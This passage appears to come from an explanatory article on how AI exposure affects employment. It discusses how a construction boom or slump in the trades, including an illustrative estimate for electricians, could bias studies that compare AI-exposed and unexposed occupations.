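Suppose a building boom adds 5% to the employment of both young and older workers in the unexposed industries. Both brackets then fall by 5 points, so the boom cancels out. Like the check on older workers, the calculation fails if the boom mostly brings in young workers. The study also applies it to the 2001 recession and other past downturns to see whether the recent gap is unusual, since young people always suffer when firms stop hiring.

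### If construction slows

Low exposure to AI has not protected the trades from the business cycle. In unemployment records, people in the least exposed occupations are usually more likely to claim benefits than office workers, and their risk varies more with the seasons, largely because of construction. Higher interest rates, a fall in AI companies' share prices or a shortage of power for new sites could reduce the number of construction projects.

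The official projections would not show such a slump in advance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment only for 2035, so a boom until 2028 and a crash in 2029 could fit the same 9% growth. If, for illustration, data-centre projects employed one electrician in twenty and all of that work stopped, about 42,000 electricians would need other jobs, which is more than half of the growth projected for the decade. Apprentices would probably lose out first, since a contractor with too little work can stop taking them on without dismissing anyone.

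A slump that cut jobs in the trades would also distort research on AI by narrowing the employment gap between exposed and unexposed occupations. AI would then seem to be doing less harm to office workers, even if nothing had changed for them.
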